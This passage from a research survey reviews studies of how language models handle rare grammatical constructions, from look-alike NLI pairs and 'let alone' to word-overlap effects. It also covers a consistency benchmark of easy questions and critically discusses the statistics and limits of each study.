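| GPT-4o | 88% | 96% | 58% | 57% |
| o1 | 90% | 90% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 73% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 91% | 52% | 50% |
| People | 90% | – | 83% | – |

GPT-4o and o1 matched people on the familiar constructions but did far worse than people on constructions that look like them. For example, GPT-4o answered that *I bought the apples fresh* contradicts the claim that the apples were completely fresh beforehand. Solved examples helped most models with the familiar constructions but hardly affected the look-alikes. Examples from SNLI did not help even with the familiar constructions, and asking the models to explain their answers step by step did not help either.

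Accuracy on the familiar constructions only roughly predicts accuracy on the look-alikes. Without solved examples, the rank correlation between the two across the five models is 0.6, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six. The most accurate model on the familiar constructions, o1, ranked third on the look-alikes, though Scivetti and colleagues ran it on only some of the familiar pairs to save money.

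The human scores are less reliable than they appear. They measure how often a second member of the research team agreed with the original label. For the familiar constructions, the researchers revised the hypotheses until agreement reached 90%, so that figure partly reflects the editing. The look-alike set has only 99 pairs, which gives GPT-4o's score a standard error of about 5 points. The 12-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 could be due to chance, but the 25-point gap between GPT-4o and people is about four times its own standard error.

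Scivetti and colleagues also calculated how many times better a real drop explains the scores than equal difficulty does. The ratio was about 4 for people, 2,700 for Llama 3 70B and 360 million for GPT-4o. They conclude that the look-alikes are harder for models than for people. Each ratio compares one group's two scores, not models with people, but the size of the gaps supports their conclusion.

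The reason for these failures is less clear. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models carry over the meaning of the more familiar construction, which often appears with one typical verb, as the resultative does with *make*. A model that always did this would get nearly every look-alike pair wrong, because the test covers both meanings of the same sentence. It would accept that burying the scholars brought them to life and reject that they had been alive before. The better models scored around 50%, so they did not always do this.

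Rarity may not be the main cause either. The researchers assumed that the look-alikes were less common but had no counts from the models' pretraining text, and sentences like *I introduced her to my boss* are not unusual. In all the look-alikes, the sentence pattern alone does not determine the meaning, so a model has to combine it with knowledge about burying, introducing or listening.

Some errors may also come from the labels. Unlike HANS, this test has separate labels for "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that answered "neutral" because it was uncertain whether people listening to a podcast were moving would be marked wrong if the official label was "contradiction".

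The paper also attributes the failures to the models' architecture and says they could affect safety if a model confuses a state with an effect. The experiment does not compare architectures, so it cannot support the claim that architecture is the cause. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Training on the familiar constructions

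Extra training might help if the models only lacked practice with this kind of question. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, generated 32,000 training pairs for the same eight familiar constructions. They filled templates with moderately common words and kept some verbs out of the training data. They fine-tuned two small models and tested them on Scivetti and colleagues' pairs. GPT-4o was too expensive to fine-tune, so they put three of the new examples in its prompt instead.

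| Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Look-alikes, before | Look-alikes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (examples in prompt) | 88% | 91% | 64% | 65% |

Training improved accuracy on the familiar constructions but had little effect on the look-alikes. Llama gained six points on the look-alikes, which passed the five-point threshold Mackintosh and colleagues had set for a real improvement, but they discounted the gain because Llama had started at chance. The gain amounts to about six sentence pairs, and the two papers' scores for GPT-4o on the look-alikes, 58% and 64%, also differ by six points.

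Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and do not acquire a general understanding of constructions. Their training data give only limited support for this, because the new pairs contained no look-alikes to show that the same sentence pattern can have a second meaning. Similarly, BERT began to reject all passives when its extra training included invalid passives but no valid ones. A fairer test of whether these models can learn the distinction would train them on some look-alikes and test them on others.

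The generated pairs may also have been too easy. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 94 of the labels, but found that many entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise and that many contradictions depended on a single opposite word. Models trained on such data could learn the shortcuts that the project was meant to avoid.

### Learning the form before the meaning

*Let alone* is a better case for studying rarity because researchers can count how often it occurs. In *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, the construction places the two rocks on a scale and implies that the second is harder to lift. Its grammar is also unusual, since it normally needs a negation and, unlike *and*, cannot join two complete clauses.

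Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained small language models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. *Let alone* occurred fewer than 300 times in this text. The researchers tested each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences in a pair. Each example had two objects, and it counted as correct only if the model was right with the objects in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.

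The models scored between 88% and 99% on the grammar. For example, they preferred sentences with the required negation and avoided joining full clauses. They learned these rules even when the researchers had removed every sentence with *let alone* or a similar expression from the training text, so they must have inferred much of the grammar from more common constructions.

The models scored 4.9% on the meaning of *let alone*. After *I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses*, they should have found it more likely that the black pair was more expensive. They could score this far below chance without having learned the opposite meaning, because a model that prefers one colour word in a certain position gets one order right and the other wrong, and therefore scores zero. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94% on the same material, but it was tested with questions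 in a prompt rather than by comparing its probabilities.

The coloured objects may have made the test unnecessarily hard, since red and black sunglasses don't suggest a scale. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, therefore used pairs with an obvious scale, such as tiny and huge rocks. They also added three related expressions, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*.

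The difficulty with obvious scales is that a model may give the right answer from general knowledge. Any good model should expect a tiny rock to be easier to lift than a huge one. The researchers therefore measured how much the construction changed that expectation. A sentence's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so an unlikely sentence has a high surprisal. For a first sentence *S*, they calculated

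$$\Delta(S) = -\log p(T_{\text{implausible}}\mid S) + \log p(T_{\text{plausible}}\mid S).$$

Here the plausible follow-up *T* is that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one, and the implausible one replaces *easier* with *harder*. The model passes if Δ is larger after the sentence with *let alone* than after the same sentence with *or*. For instance, if Δ is 1.0 with *or* and 1.8 with *let alone*, the construction has strengthened the expectation and the model passes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

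In a test of 36 models, all but one of those with fewer than about 400 million weights scored at or below chance on meaning, however much text they had trained on. Most of the larger models did better than chance, and a few exceeded 90%. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.67. Even very small models did well on grammar, so a good grammar score is weak evidence that a model understands the construction.

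The same order appears during training. Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion weights, reached its peak accuracy on the grammar of these expressions early in pretraining. Its accuracy on their meaning rose above chance only after its scores on a general grammar benchmark had stopped improving. Between checkpoints, improvements in accuracy on meaning correlated with improvements in knowledge of physical relations between objects, at 0.48, but had almost no correlation with improvements in grammar.

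Pythia's final version did not rely entirely on general knowledge. The sentence *I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one* absurdly implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. The model gave that conclusion a higher probability with *let alone* than with *or*, although the effect was less reliable than with sensible sentences. The two smaller models that the researchers tracked during training relied more on plausibility.

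These expressions are far rarer than most of the constructions in HANS. *Let alone* occurs about four times per million tokens in the pretraining text of the Olmo 3 models, whereas Stoops and Montag counted over 10,000 passives per million words of writing. Of the four expressions, Pythia learned *let alone* most steadily and reached its best accuracy on it earliest. The words *much less* appear together more often, but more than half of those occurrences are phrases like *much less money* rather than the construction. When only uses of the construction are counted, *let alone* is probably the most frequent and least ambiguous of the four, which would explain why Pythia learned it first. With only four expressions, this evidence is only suggestive.

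Kumon and Yanaka found a similar delay with filler-gap sentences. Embedded questions like *The man knows who the teacher liked* are about 15 times as common in one sample of English as pseudo-clefts like *Who the teacher liked is the doctor*. Pythia 1B's handling of embedded questions was close to its final state after 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Its handling of pseudo-clefts was still developing after 10,000 steps, but by the end of training it used the same mechanism for both.

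Rarity in pretraining text probably does not explain BERT's failures on HANS passives, since passives are thousands of times more common than *let alone*.

### Word overlap inside large models

Large models also still show some reliance on word overlap, the oldest shortcut in NLI. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent sentences internally, using groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes the meaning. Such a group might be *The dog chased the cat*, *The cat was pursued by the dog* and *The cat chased the dog*.

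At each layer, each sentence was turned into a single list of numbers, for example by averaging the model's output over the words. A model passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words caused failures at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Instruction training barely changed the first half of the network and improved the second half, but did not eliminate these failures.

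The researchers also tested models trained specifically to place sentences with similar meanings close together. These models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but they still did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. HANS's subject-object swaps also change who did what to whom.

The experiment shows that a strong signal of shared wording remains available throughout the network, so a model has to learn to override it. It does not show that large models use overlap as a shortcut when they label NLI pairs. A prompted model does not choose its answer by measuring the distance between two averaged representations, and averaging may itself blur word order. The result applies more directly to search engines and other systems that do compare sentences this way.

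Including information about word relations in the prompt may help models with single words. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) looked up relations between premise and hypothesis words in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. They separated relations that support entailment, such as *dog* to *animal*, from those that count against it, such as *dog* to *cat*. Adding these groups to the prompt improved accuracy by about 10% for some models, mostly on non-entailed pairs. This method addresses gaps in word knowledge, like ESIM's failure on *Mars* and *Venus*, but it would not help with a subject-object swap, where both sentences contain the same words.

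### Consistency on easy questions

The gap between a good average and dependable performance also exists outside NLI, including in the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 easy questions, some of which include a picture. In one picture question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so researchers can check whether a model that answers one can also answer the others.

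The researchers at Google tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and succeeded at least once in every family of variants. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

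Part of this fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to run a task many times without checking the results.

Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak spots, as HANS scores do. A random selection of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors.

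Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. The benchmark is evidence that high average accuracy can still hide unreliable performance in 2026, but it does not measure how well these models understand rare sentence structures.
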